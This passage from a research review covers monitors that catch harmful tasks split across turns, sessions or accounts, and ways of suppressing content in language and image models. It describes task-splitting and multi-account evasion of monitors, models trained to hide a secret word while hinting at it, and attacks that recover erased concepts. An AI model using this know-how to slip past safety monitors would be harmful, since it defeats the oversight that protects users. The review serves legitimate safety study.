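The same problem arises within a single company when one person uses several accounts. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, assume that a company can trace a person's requests to one stable account. They admit that a determined person could use several, but argue that this takes effort and may create unusual patterns that the company can spot. They also suggest that AI companies could borrow identity checks from banking. Such checks would make cumulative limits easier to apply, but would require every user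 to identify themselves.

### Monitors that read the whole conversation

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 found that splitting a harmful task into harmless-looking requests can succeed where a direct request fails. Instead of applying the leakage formula, most research on defences has examined the more practical question of whether a monitor, usually a second AI model, catches more misuse when it reads more of the record.

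Pramod and colleagues compared monitors on a benchmark of about 6,200 transcripts involving AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools such as email. Some transcripts contain harmful tasks that a user has divided into parts, and others are harmless counterparts. With false alarms limited to at most 10% of harmless transcripts, a monitor that saw only the agent's current message caught 78% of the divided tasks, while one that read the whole conversation up to that point caught 96%.

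The monitors did much worse on timing, which the researchers measured by counting how often a monitor's first flag fell between the agent's first harmful step and the completion of the task. The monitor with 96% recall achieved this in only 17% of harmful transcripts, and the best one did so in 50%. Nearly all of the shortfall came from flags raised too early, often on preparatory steps that did no direct harm. The researchers also re-tested cumulative monitors that Chen and colleagues designed in 2025. Two of these caught 94% and 95% of the divided tasks, but placed their first flag in the right interval only 14% and 26% of the time.

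The box game suggests why it is hard to decide when a monitor should intervene. Asking whether the number is above four looks the same whether the contestant is planning two more questions or has already lost interest. A monitor that intervenes at that point is predicting what the contestant will do next, and it will sometimes stop someone who was not going to continue.

Monitors also flagged many users who had received nothing harmful. Pramod and colleagues copied harmful transcripts and changed the copies so that the agent refuses at the first harmful step. With most of the models tested, monitors that judged the agent's actions still flagged 28% to 48% of these copies. These figures are somewhat uncertain because a single AI model wrote all the agents' replies in the benchmark, and AI raters marked where the harm began in divided tasks. Two models that rated the same 40 transcripts chose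 exactly the same message in 27 of them.

*Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions* (Guo, Xu and Ritter, 2026) introduces TrajSafe, a monitor that reads the conversation before each reply and can privately advise the assistant. Its advice includes asking about the user's purpose, steering towards a related safe task and refusing outright. In training, the researchers rewarded it for conversations that ended harmlessly, for staying silent with benign users, and for intervening only once or twice with malicious ones.

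The tests of TrajSafe used 132 malicious and 146 benign scenarios, with an AI model playing the user. With the small open model Llama-3.1-8B as the assistant, TrajSafe reduced the share of malicious conversations that produced harmful content from 86% to 10%. The assistant wrongly refused benign users in 11.6% of scenarios, up from 8.9% with no monitor. On scenarios from a separate collection that TrajSafe had not trained on, harmful conversations fell from 73% to 15%, so the monitor kept much of its protective effect.

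The other safeguards read the same conversation history as TrajSafe, but that was evidently not enough. When OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard screened only the user's side before each reply, 30% of the malicious conversations were still harmful, and wrongful refusals rose to 55%. TrajSafe did better because it was trained in when and how to step in. The users in the test were simulated, though, and real people who meant harm might behave less predictably.

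### Monitors that link conversations and accounts

A monitor that keeps no record after a conversation ends cannot connect questions asked in separate conversations. The 2025 benchmark by Brown and colleagues tests whether a longer memory helps. They wanted questions on which a model's help would make a measurable difference, so they kept only those that weak models got wrong, that a safety-trained model refused, and on which several strong, more compliant models agreed. This left 50 biology questions out of 4,800 candidates, and they added others on cybersecurity. They then measured how much a strong model's answers raised a weak model's success rate, which is a coarser version of comparing the reader's probability before and after.

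They report detection performance as AUC, the chance that a detector ranks a random harmful item above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. On single requests from divided tasks, the safety classifier Llama Guard scored 0.60. Training on examples of the same kind raised this to 0.76, compared with 0.89 for jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to get a model to drop its safeguards.

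The researchers then kept up to 30 of each user's most suspicious requests and had a model judge them together. The trained classifier improved only from 0.76 to 0.79, but Llama-3-70B, a larger general-purpose model, improved from 0.71 to 0.86. As in the TrajSafe comparison, extra history helped most when the model could use it well. False alarms rose considerably for every detector when harmful requests were a small part of a user's record.

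*Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) uses a checklist instead. Experts list the components that each kind of harmful project needs. After each session, an AI model reads the assistant's replies and ticks off any components they supplied. The ticks accumulate under the user's ID, and the system flags the user once enough of a list is complete. This resembles counting the remaining boxes. Asking for the same thing twice adds nothing, and harmless sessions don't dilute the record.

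On 336 scenarios, Magnet caught 75% of the misuse, while a detector that judged each session separately caught 45%. Magnet's published scores imply that about 95% of the cases it flagged were misuse, compared with 96% for the other detector. However, the test covered only two kinds of harmful project, and a checklist can't catch a project that no expert has thought of. It also misses any component that the user already had. Flagging users before the list is complete partly makes up for this, but risks flagging more innocent people.

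Neither of these systems helps if a person spreads requests over several accounts. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that groups requests from all users by meaning. When a group contains enough moderately suspicious requests, a language model reads them together and decides whether they belong to one harmful effort. Few requests reach this stage, so about 99% of traffic sees almost no delay.

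In simulated traffic with ten harmless conversations for every harmful one, this monitor caught between 81% and 87% of harmful efforts while refusing something in 2.4% to 3.1% of harmless conversations. A monitor that read one conversation at a time caught 75% at a false-alarm rate of 2.7%. With a hundred harmless conversations for every harmful one, the linking monitor caught 66% and the other caught 55%, both at a false-alarm rate of about 1.5%. Brown and colleagues say that their monitor doesn't solve the problem, and that someone who works hard to disguise related tasks can still hide evidence.

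Even a low false-alarm rate affects many people when misuse is rare. One stream in the harder test could contain 272 harmful conversations and 27,200 harmless ones, so a 1.5% false-alarm rate would flag about 400 harmless conversations. On a real service, harmful conversations would probably be much rarer still, so nearly everyone the monitor stopped could be innocent. Linking accounts may also bring a person under suspicion partly because of what strangers have asked. The monitor also has no record of the answers a user gets from another company's model.

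## Experiments on language models trained to avoid a word or topic

Unlike monitoring, training with rewards and penalties changes what a model tends to produce. If a developer penalises only explicit content, the standard formula for this kind of training predicts that implied content will become more common, even though nobody rewarded it.

### Where the lost probability goes

Training a model only to earn the highest possible reward would push it towards producing the same top-scoring output every time. Developers therefore add a pull towards the original model, and the quantity to maximise becomes:

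```
average reward − β × KL
```

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the original ones, and β sets how much that movement costs. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that the best possible result is:

```
new probability = old probability × exp(reward / β) / Z
```

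A penalty counts as a negative reward, and Z is the number that makes the new probabilities add up to 1. The proof rewrites the quantity being maximised as a constant minus β times the divergence between the new model and the distribution in the formula. That divergence is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise, so the quantity is largest when they are identical.

Suppose a novelist asks a model to continue a scene about Anna and Tom's evening. Of the model's continuations, 60% are explicit, 10% imply sex but stop at the closed door, and 30% have the couple say goodnight on the landing, with no sex described or implied. The developer gives explicit scenes a reward of −5β and the others a reward of zero.

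| Scene | Old probability | exp(reward/β) | Product | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit | 0.60 | 0.0067 | 0.004 | about 1% |
| Closed-door (implied) | 0.10 | 1 | 0.100 | about 25% |
| Goodnight (unrelated) | 0.30 | 1 | 0.300 | about 74% |

Closed-door scenes are now two and a half times as common as before, but the model still produces only one for every three goodnights, so the training hasn't taught it to prefer hints. Most of the probability that explicit scenes lost went to the goodnights. A harsher penalty would change little, since even a total ban would give 25% closed-door scenes and 75% goodnights. Korbak and colleagues describe a similar case, a chatbot that must never curse, in which all other strings keep their original probabilities apart from rescaling.

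Small differences in reward between the two permitted scenes matter much more. If raters prefer the closed-door scene because it is closer to what the novelist wanted, and give it an extra β, its share rises to 47%. If they find it too suggestive and penalise it by 2β, its share falls to 4%. Raters may well disagree about whether to reward or penalise it. In two earlier studies that Korbak and colleagues cite, raters agreed on only 68% and 72% of comparisons.

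Training that makes explicit scenes less likely might also reduce closed-door scenes that begin the same way, even if nobody has penalised them. The formula treats every output separately, but in a real model all outputs depend on the same weights. Experiments are needed to determine how far a model generalises in this way.

The formula also describes an ideal end point. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) notes that many practical algorithms only approximate the objective behind it. When training directly lowers an output's probability, *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) finds that the lost probability goes mostly to whichever output was already most likely, instead of spreading across the other outputs in proportion to their probabilities. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) describes the same problem in direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method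 that trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Unrelated answers can become rarer along with the rejected ones. A penalty on explicit scenes could therefore produce far more closed-door scenes than the formula predicts, or hardly any, depending on which continuation was most likely to begin with.

### Models taught to hint

A model can learn to convey a word that it never writes. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, trained 20 copies of Google's Gemma 2 9B to play a version of Taboo, the party game in which a player describes a word without saying it. Each copy had its own secret word, such as "smile". Another model wrote the training conversations, in which an assistant gave clues and a user guessed wrongly or asked for another clue. The secret word never appeared in these conversations, so each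 copy had to infer it from the clues.

None of the copies gave the word when the researchers asked for it directly. But a separate model that read the clues named the right word in 54.5% of its attempts, and at least once in ten attempts for 95% of the copies.

The researchers also looked for the secret word inside the models using the logit lens, a technique that shows which next word a model would favour if its calculation stopped at an intermediate layer. In the "smile" model, "smile" had a high probability in several later layers while the model was writing clues that never contained the word. For 75% of the models, the secret word was among the technique's top five candidates on at least one of ten prompts. For 35%, it was the top candidate on at least one prompt.

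These internal results probably overstate how easy the secret is to find, because the original 20 copies were trained only on the game. In a follow-up, *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) mixed the Taboo conversations with ten times as much ordinary chat. They explain that an earlier set of models, trained without the ordinary chat, had developed internal patterns biased towards the secret, which made it unrealistically easy to find.

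In the new models, tools that examine the model's internals still helped an auditor identify the word while the model was giving clues. They helped little when the model refused a direct question, because it could refuse without drawing on the secret word. The concept was therefore active when the model needed it to write a hint, but often inactive when the model refused.

The follow-up also included another kind of model, closer to everyday use. It learned from 500 examples to give advice suited to a woman, or in another version a man, while denying that it knew the user's gender. Any single answer might look unremarkable, but someone who read enough of its advice could work out the gender it denied knowing.

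*Activation Oracles* (2025) describes models trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity. These oracles beat earlier internal methods at naming the secrets of 20 Taboo models. But *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026), which uses a version of the game rebuilt on the newer Qwen3-8B, reports that further training can give such oracles blind spots for particular concepts. An oracle's failure to find a concept is therefore weak evidence that the concept is absent.

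All of these models conveyed their secrets because researchers had trained them on examples of doing so, which a developer who penalises a word does not provide.

### Hints that nobody asked for

Language models also express concepts indirectly without being trained to hint at them. *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?* (2024) named this semantic leakage. When asked to complete a sentence about the favourite food of a man who likes koalas, GPT-4o answered "eucalyptus leaves". The model had not been told to avoid koalas, so this early work concerned stray associations rather than suppression.

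In *Can You Keep a Secret?*, Holtzman and West (2026) gave models a secret word and asked them to write a short story without mentioning the word or hinting at it in any way. A second model then saw two stories written with different secret words and had to pick the one that matched a given word, so random guessing would be right half the time. In another condition, the instructions told the writing model to avoid any theme or image connected with the word.

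| Writer | Told not to reveal the word | Told to avoid all associations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79% | 27% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78% | 25% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 78% | 48% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 71% | 26% |
| Grok 4 | 64% | 30% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 45% | 21% |
| GPT-5.4 | 42% | 9% |

No story contained its secret word, but when the word was "lighthouse", Opus wrote about an old man who climbs a spiral staircase to polish a great lens, and the reader named the word at once. Scores well below 50% are also informative, because they mean that the writer avoided the word's meaning so strongly that the reader reliably chose the other story. For example, when trying to avoid "patience", Opus wrote about a man who smashes plates and drives too fast. When hiding a word, Sonnet wrote about lighthouses in at least ten stories out of fifteen, but not when the word was "lighthouse", so anyone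 who had read its other stories could have noticed that lighthouses were missing.

Only some of this is implied expression. An ordinary reader would recognise the concept in the lighthouse story, but nobody would think of patience after reading the plate-smashing story. When the reader had to name the secret without a choice of stories, it succeeded in 45 of 210 trials under the ordinary instruction and in 2 of 210 when the writer avoided all associations. The harder instruction therefore nearly eliminated recognisable hints, though it left a statistical trace. The readers were also AI models, and Holtzman and West leave a formal test with people to future work.

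The secrecy instruction doesn't seem to have caused the hints. When the prompt gave the word without mentioning secrecy, readers correctly matched stories from four of the five main models 97% to 100% of the time. Asking for secrecy lowered the rate by 20 to 27 points for three of these models and by much more for GPT-5.4. Opus stayed at 78% either way. The likelier cause is the word's presence in the prompt. Holtzman and West suggest that a model must attend to a word to avoid it, and that the word then influences open choices such as setting and imagery. Short jokes leave few such choices, and they didn't reveal the secrets. Opus told the same joke about atoms for 11 of the 15 secrets. A model that has learned in training to avoid a subject can do so without the prompt mentioning it, so this cause of hinting may be absent.

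Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, examined both the text and the model's internal activity. The model never named a concept when the prompt prohibited it, but named it in 10% of outputs when the prompt didn't raise the subject. Its text was still slightly closer in meaning to the concept when the concept was prohibited (a standardised effect of 0.23). For example, models that had to avoid mentioning self-harm often wrote about crisis management and safety planning. Most readers would guess the missing subject from that, and developers may want models to respond this way when the subject is self-harm.

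Simple classifiers could also detect the prohibited concept in the model's internal activity. The signal was strongest when the prompt asked for the concept, weaker when it prohibited the concept, and much weaker when it never raised it. The pattern held when the prompt described the concept without naming it, so the classifiers weren't just detecting the word. Ramnauth and Scassellati don't establish whether this activity causes the change in the text.

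One study found no general rebound, meaning that prohibiting a concept did not generally make it more prominent than asking for it. *Don't Think of the White Bear* (2025) reported that models became more likely to output a word after being told not to mention it, especially when related material followed the instruction. The results may be compatible, since the 2025 study tracked the forbidden word itself under distraction. Both studies used instructions rather than training models to avoid anything.

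### Training that targets a subject or a phrase

Castricato, Lile and colleagues (2024), in *Suppressing Pink Elephants with Direct Principle Feedback*, trained models to avoid discussing a given entity, the "pink elephant", and to discuss a preferred "grey elephant" instead. For instance, a shop might want its chatbot to recommend its own brand and leave out a rival's. The researchers produced critiques and revisions of unsuitable answers, then used DPO to train a model to prefer the revisions. Their 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 matched the much larger GPT-4 on their test. The test measured whether models avoided discussing the entity, not whether their answers brought it to mind for readers.

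Later work has applied such training to thousands of phrases at once. In *Antislop*, Paech, Roush and colleagues (2025) targeted expressions that models overuse, such as "voice barely above a whisper" and the name Elara. Their method lowers the probability of each expression's first word or word fragment and raises the probability of several alternatives, such as Nadia or Freya for Elara. It removed 83% to 92% of the unwanted phrases from Gemma 3 12B, and writing quality barely changed. DPO on the same examples removed 80% to 82%, but reduced the variety of the model's vocabulary to between 74% and 91% of its original level. This loss would be expected if probability became concentrated on a few favoured words, but it doesn't follow from the formula.

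Paech and colleagues wanted to get rid of clichés, so a character who now speaks "very softly" is a success. Their suppression figures wouldn't show that the stories still contained whispering, which would be a failure if the aim had been to remove it. Other researchers have found that penalising particular strings in a model's written reasoning can lead the model to use substitutes for them.

Copyright researchers have measured copied wording and copied content separately. *CopyBench* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models reproduced passages from novels almost word for word, and whether their supposedly original stories reused a novel's events or characters. A filter that blocks copied word sequences as the model writes cut Llama 3 70B's literal copying from 10.5% to 0.6% of cases. Copying of events went from 6.9% to 7.2%, and of characters from 15.6% to 15.5%.

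The study measured literal copying with prompts to continue a passage, and the other kinds of copying with prompts to write a new story. The filter had little verbatim text to remove from the new stories, so little could have replaced it. The result is therefore not good evidence for the penalty formula, but it does show that a safeguard against copied wording can leave copied plots untouched.

Chen and colleagues also compared models before and after general training to follow instructions, with mixed results. In Meta's instruction-trained version of Llama 3 70B, literal copying fell to 0.2%, copying of events to 1.2% and copying of characters to 4.2%, so copied content fell along with copied wording. In Mixtral 8x7B, literal copying fell from 1.0% to 0.1% and copying of characters from 6.9% to 2.9%, but copying of events rose from 1.3% to 2.0%. The companies keep their training data secret,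 so outsiders cannot tell whether any of it targeted copying.

### Unlearning a book or a fact

Machine unlearning aims to remove knowledge from a trained model without training a new one. If it worked completely, the model would retain no knowledge to hint at. *Who's Harry Potter?* (2023) is a well-known early attempt. After unlearning, the model described Harry Potter as a British actor, writer and director, and his two best friends as "a talking cat and a dragon". The paper described its method as approximate unlearning.

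Within months, *The Boy Who Survived* (2024) argued that removing knowledge of Harry Potter from the model was harder than the original work had reported, and *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* (2024) found that the model still produced facts about the books when asked in a different form.

*Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs* (2024), which tested simpler guardrails as an alternative, includes an accidental example of a hint. When asked about Hermione's time-travel device, a Llama 2 model replied that it had never heard of such a thing, but added stage directions in which it "giggles nervously" and "winks". The paper lists this reply as a correct case of unlearning. A human reader would take the winks to mean that the model knew about the device, though they may only reflect a chatty style.

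More recent tests go beyond asking a single direct question. *Leak@k* (2025) criticises evaluations that examine only a model's most likely answer, because a forbidden answer may appear over repeated attempts. In the example of Anna and Tom, the most likely answer might contain only a goodnight. But if 1% of answers contained an explicit scene, a hundred attempts would have a 63% chance of producing at least one. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) found that questions requiring several steps of reasoning could elicit supposedly forgotten facts. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) found traces of such facts in models' internal activity and proposes training against a classifier that detects them.

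*ShadowBench* (2026) comes closest to separating a name from its associations, because it tests direct recall of an entity and the survival of indirect associations separately. In Qwen3-8B, the most effective method cut the direct score, which measures overlap with the reference text, from 0.311 to 0.112, but accuracy on the indirect test fell only from 100 to 65. In Llama-3-8B, indirect accuracy fell to between 35 and 40, but those models also scored only 37 to 52 out of 100 on a sanity check, so much of the apparent forgetting was general damage.

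Jha, Allouah and colleagues (2026), in *What to Forget in Unlearning?*, studied requests to stop a model reproducing a song or book. When training examples were chosen by matching words or exact passages, suppression was often weak. A developer who defines a subject by its wording can therefore miss much of the material that supports the model's knowledge of it, even when the goal is only to stop verbatim copying.

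A model that retains knowledge of a subject could hint at it, but retaining the knowledge doesn't make hints likely. These tests use questions designed to draw the knowledge out, and a model could reveal it in every test yet never allude to the subject in ordinary use.

### The experiment that is missing

There is good evidence that models can learn to hint from examples, and fairly good evidence that they sometimes hint when a prompt names what they must avoid. There seems to be no direct test of whether a penalty on explicit content is enough by itself to make a language model imply that content more often. To test this, researchers would have to train a model without examples of hinting, leave the forbidden subject out of its instructions, and have people judge its outputs before and after training.

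The ratio of implied outputs to unrelated ones would be the useful number. In the worked example it was one to three before training, and the formula predicts that it will stay the same. A higher ratio after training would mean that training had favoured hints beyond the effect of removing explicit outputs, while a lower one would mean that the model had generalised from avoiding explicit scenes to avoiding suggestive ones.

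Such a test could also use models whose developers suppressed a subject for their own reasons. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) studies censored Chinese models to recover suppressed knowledge. Measuring how often such models allude to a censored subject unprompted is a different task, and would require comparing each model with an uncensored version of itself.

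## Experiments on removing nudity and artistic styles from image generators

Researchers who study image generators have come closer to the missing experiment. Since 2023 they have published many methods of concept erasure, which changes a generator's weights so that it no longer produces a chosen concept. They usually compare the generator's pictures before and after the change, and often test on nudity and the style of Vincent van Gogh. But they mostly measure what the pictures show and seldom study what a viewer would infer from them.

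### How a diffusion model draws a picture

Most of these studies use Stable Diffusion, a diffusion-based image generator whose weights anyone can download. Developers train a diffusion model by adding random noise to captioned pictures and teaching the model to predict that noise. To generate a new picture, the program starts with pure noise and repeatedly subtracts some of the noise the model predicts, often 50 times, until a clear picture remains. Stable Diffusion does this on a compressed version of the picture, which a decoder then expands.

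The prompt influences every step. The model makes two predictions for the same noisy picture, one with the prompt and one without. The difference between them is the direction in which the prompt pulls the picture, and the program exaggerates that pull:

```
prediction used = unprompted + α × (prompted − unprompted)
```

The guidance scale α is greater than 1, and 7.5 is a typical value. A higher α makes the picture follow the prompt more closely.

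### The objective of Erased Stable Diffusion

An early and much-copied erasure method turns this pull around. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, called it Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD). It needs no pictures, only the name of the concept. They kept one copy of the model frozen and trained a second copy towards this target:

```
ε_new(x, c, t)  ←  ε_old(x, t) − η × [ ε_old(x, c, t) − ε_old(x, t) ]
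```

Each ε is a noise prediction, `x` is a partly noisy picture, `t` is the step it has reached, and `c` is the name of the concept, such as "nudity". The left side is the new copy's prediction when the prompt includes the concept, and `ε_old(x, t)` is the frozen copy's prediction with no prompt. The bracketed term is the change in the frozen copy's prediction when the concept is added to the prompt, and η sets how strongly to push the new copy's prediction in the opposite direction.

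Suppose that at one point in the picture the frozen copy predicts 0.2 without a prompt and 0.5 with the word "nudity", so the word adds 0.3. With η at 1, the new copy learns to predict 0.2 − 0.3, or −0.1, when it gets the word. If its unprompted prediction stays at 0.2 and α is 7.5, the prediction used in drawing is −2.05, compared with 2.45 in the original model. The word now shifts the prediction away from nudity by 2.25, the same amount by which it used to shift it towards nudity.

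Gandikota and colleagues derived this target from a statement about probabilities:

```
new probability of a picture ∝ old probability / (probability that it fits the concept)^η
```

The formula resembles the one for penalising a language model, but here the penalty rises with the probability that a picture fits the erased concept. For example, the original model might put the chance that a picture fits "nudity" at 0.9 for an openly naked figure, 0.3 for bare shoulders above a sheet and 0.03 for a woman in a winter coat. With η at 1, the sheet picture would become three times as common relative to the naked figure, but a tenth as common relative to the coat picture. In theory, erasure should therefore also discourage implied nudity, to the extent that the original model associates such pictures with the word. This prediction needs testing because real training only approximates the formula.

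The method has two versions because the prompt influences the model only through certain layers, called cross-attention layers. Training only those layers gives ESD-x, which removes a style when the prompt names the artist. Training the other layers gives ESD-u, which works regardless of the prompt's wording. Gandikota and colleagues recommend ESD-u for nudity because a generator may produce nude images even when the user doesn't request them. When they used ESD-u on Van Gogh's style, it also removed features of that style from images in other artists' styles.

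"Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models" reports a test of nudity removal on 4,703 prompts that tend to produce inappropriate pictures, many of which don't mention nudity. NudeNet, a program that detects exposed body parts, found them in 796 pictures from the original model. It found them in 417 from Stable Diffusion 2.0, whose developers had filtered explicit pictures out of the training data and retrained the model, which took 150,000 hours of processor time. ESD-u, the paper's fine-tuning method, reduced the number to 134 after a thousand small training steps.

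Raising η, which sets the strength of the erasure, removes more nudity but also makes the model worse at drawing ordinary objects such as golf balls and parachutes. With η at 1, the method erased 83% of the nudity and made the model 7% worse at drawing these objects. With η at 10, it erased 92% and made the model 34% worse.

Some objects only partly disappeared. After the researchers erased churches from the model, a classifier still recognised a church in 54% of the pictures that should have contained one, down from 74%. In some pictures, the model drew the building without its crosses. A hint would do the opposite, for example by showing a cross but no church.

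### Avoidance and destruction

A model that no longer draws a concept may still be able to draw it. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani et al., 2025) describes two ways erasure might work. In avoidance, the model keeps its ability to draw the concept, but the prompt no longer steers it there, so the image could be of anything. In destruction, the prompt still steers the model towards the concept, but the model now assigns pictures of it a very low probability, so it draws something similar instead.

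To tell these apart, Lu and colleagues tested seven erasure methods on ten objects and three painting styles, generating over 100,000 pictures. One test searched automatically for an input that would bring the concept back. In another, the original model began a picture and the edited model finished it. A third added extra noise at each step, which moved the edited model further from its usual path. The table gives the average share of pictures in which a classifier recognised the concept.

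| Method | Concept named | Input found by search | Picture begun by the original model | Extra noise | Unrelated concepts (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4% | 71% | 62% | 22% | 75% |
| ESD-x | 4% | 66% | 55% | 31% | 71% |
| RECE | 4% | 58% | 45% | 13% | 72% |
| ESD-u | 1% | 32% | 37% | 28% | 70% |
| Task Vector | 2% | 6% | 6% | 11% | 60% |
| STEREO | 0% | 6% | 21% | 1% | 53% |
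| Gradient ascent | 1% | 1% | 3% | 3% | 52% |

In the third test column, the original model had completed ten of the 50 steps. UCE and RECE edit the cross-attention weights with a formula instead of training them. Gradient ascent trains the model directly to make the concept less likely.

All seven methods look successful when the prompt names the concept, but their results differ on the other tests. Concepts erased by UCE and ESD-x came back readily, which suggests that the models were avoiding these concepts but could still draw them. Gradient ascent left little to recover, but the model also became much worse at drawing unrelated things. Whether a method looks thorough depends partly on the test. STEREO withstood the search and the extra noise fairly well, but when it finished pictures that the original model had begun, the concept appeared in a fifth of them.

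In another test, the researchers hid part of a picture and had the edited model fill it in. The model edited with the Task Vector method, which had held up well against the search, still filled in a recognisable *Starry Night*. The classifier's scores on this test were 62% to 69% for every method, but they are less informative because they were based on the whole picture, including the part left visible.

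The distinction between destruction and avoidance matters for implied content because the two should produce different substitutes. Lu and colleagues found that gradient ascent and Task Vector tended to replace an erased concept with the same alternative each time, while the two ESD versions gave more varied pictures. If destruction makes a model produce the nearest likely picture, destroying its knowledge of nudity might well lead to figures under sheets or behind shower doors. Avoidance would be more likely to produce something unrelated. Lu and colleagues didn't test nudity, so these are predictions.

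### Damage to related concepts

Erasing a concept from an image generator can leave much of it in place and still damage related concepts. In *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, Saha, Saha and colleagues (2025) tested six erasure methods on 79 everyday objects in 11 broad classes, such as vehicles and furniture. They varied the size, colour and material of each object to make 5,056 prompts, and generated four pictures per prompt.

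Erasing a broad class mostly failed to remove its members. A model that would no longer draw a "vehicle" still drew cars and bicycles. In seven of the 11 classes, all six methods left members of the erased class recognisable in more than 80% of pictures. In the other four, the figure ranged from 57% to 82%. It was between 86% and 97% for the original model, so in some classes erasure affected little beyond the class name.

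Across all types of targets, the methods cut recognition of the concepts they were meant to erase from about 92% to between 23% and 35%. Recognition of the concepts they were meant to preserve also fell, from about 92% to between 53% and 68%, and it fell most for concepts similar to the target. For example, after the researchers erased blue couches, the models could no longer draw a blue chair.

They also found attribute leakage, in which a property of the erased object moves to something else in the picture. In one case the model left out a wooden bench, as intended, but drew a wooden bird. The original model already made such mistakes in about 35% of pictures, and erasure raised this to between 52% and 61%. The leak isn't implied expression, because hardly anyone who saw the wooden bird would think of a bench.

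The surviving cars appear in full, so they aren't implied expression either. They show that a concept's name may cover less than the person using it assumes. Erasing an object's variants one after another worked better than erasing them all at once, which suggests that a developer needs to list the variants that a concept includes. For nudity, the developer would have to decide in advance whether to include the sheet picture.

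### Comparisons of methods for erasing nudity

The largest comparisons of nudity erasure come from one team, which published two versions of its study. *Comprehensive Assessment and Analysis for NSFW Content Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion models* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared 14 variants of 11 methods for erasing "not safe for work" (NSFW) content, which covered sexual, violent, disturbing, hateful and political pictures. The second version, *Comprehensive Evaluation and Analysis for NSFW Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025), narrowed the content to nudity, violence and horror.

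Methods that steer image generation without changing the model's weights generally did best. The strongest setting of one, Safe Latent Diffusion, removed 92% of unsafe pictures when the team targeted all three themes together, while ESD-u removed only 5%. When the team targeted nudity alone, ESD-u removed 71% to 85%, depending on the set of prompts. The team used the same settings for every target, which probably put methods that need careful tuning at a disadvantage. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without steering, and Safe Latent Diffusion's strongest setting made ordinary pictures noticeably worse.

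Filtering the training data made little difference in this comparison, with Stable Diffusion 2.1 producing only 4% fewer nude pictures than version 1.4. Gandikota and colleagues had found a drop of nearly half for version 2.0, but version 2.1 has a looser filter, and the two teams used different prompts and detectors.

Of these comparisons, the results for horror come closest to testing content that a picture conveys without showing any one thing. On the largest set of prompts, with a short list of target words, ESD-u removed 72% of nudity but only 7% of horror. A method that also trains the model against deliberately difficult prompts removed 82% of nudity and 44% of horror. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to horror working through mood, atmosphere and symbols, whereas nudity and violence usually involve something definite, such as a body part or blood. The untuned settings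 could explain some of the gap, but steering methods, which need no training, also did somewhat worse on horror.

A small experiment in the same study tested which word to erase, using negative prompting, a basic steering method, on about 20 pictures for each word. Targeting "nudity" removed all the pictures associated with "seductive" and most of those associated with other sexual words, so the broad word covered the narrower ones, unlike with vehicles. Targeting "seductive" removed only 47% of the seductive pictures. The word describes an impression and may be too vague to give the model a clear direction to steer away from.

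### What "implicit" means in these studies

The first version of the study reports separate results for "explicit" and "implicit" unsafe prompts, labels that describe the prompt rather than how graphic the picture is. The team ran every prompt through an automatic scorer of offensive language. Among the prompts that led the original model to produce an unsafe picture, they called those with high scores explicit and those with low or moderate scores implicit.

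Offensive wording poorly predicted whether a picture would be unsafe. One set of prompts consisted entirely of highly offensive sentences from the message board 4chan, yet it produced the smallest share of unsafe pictures, because many of the sentences stated opinions and described nothing a model could draw.

Nine of the 14 variants removed a larger share of unsafe pictures when the prompts were explicit than when they were implicit. SalUn had the widest gap, removing 83% with explicit prompts and 70% with implicit ones. The other five variants did better on implicit prompts. One of them, MACE, removed 66% with implicit prompts and 57% with explicit ones. Chen and colleagues suggest that MACE depends less on wording because it learns from masked regions of unsafe pictures. These figures combine all five kinds of unsafe content, so they don't show the results for nudity alone.

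Researchers who study video generators use the word the same way. *CleanVideo* (2026) tests nudity removal with prompts that refer to nudity through euphemism and metaphor.

Studies of nudity erasure usually measure success by counting exposed body parts. If the original model responds to a prompt with a naked woman lying on a bed, the model after erasure might draw her with a sheet up to her collarbones, her shoulders bare and her dress on the floor. Any viewer would take her to be naked under the sheet, but a detector that looks for exposed breasts, buttocks and genitals would find none. The researchers would therefore record a success, as they would if the model had drawn her in a winter coat.

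The headline results therefore don't show whether the new pictures still imply the removed content. In the 2023 experiment, the number of pictures with exposed body parts fell by 662. Some of the new pictures may have resembled the sheet and others the coat, but the published count doesn't distinguish between them.

Changing the detector changes which pictures count as nudity, but not always for the better. *Beyond Text Prompts* (2026) also counts exposed feet, armpits and bellies, so a picture of a sunbather in a bikini would count as a failure, while the picture of the woman under the sheet might still pass. Chen and colleagues compared four detectors with the judgments of human annotators and chose a model that answers questions about pictures. Their question for the nudity theme included the word "seductive" along with more concrete terms. This model could flag the sheet picture, but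 it gives only one yes or no for the whole theme, so its answer would not show whether the nudity was explicit or implied.

The comparison is also a reason for caution about NudeNet. NudeNet's labels for nudity matched the annotators' on 81.8% of pictures, but the annotators found nudity in fewer than one picture in five, so a program that always answered "no" would have matched them on more than 80%.

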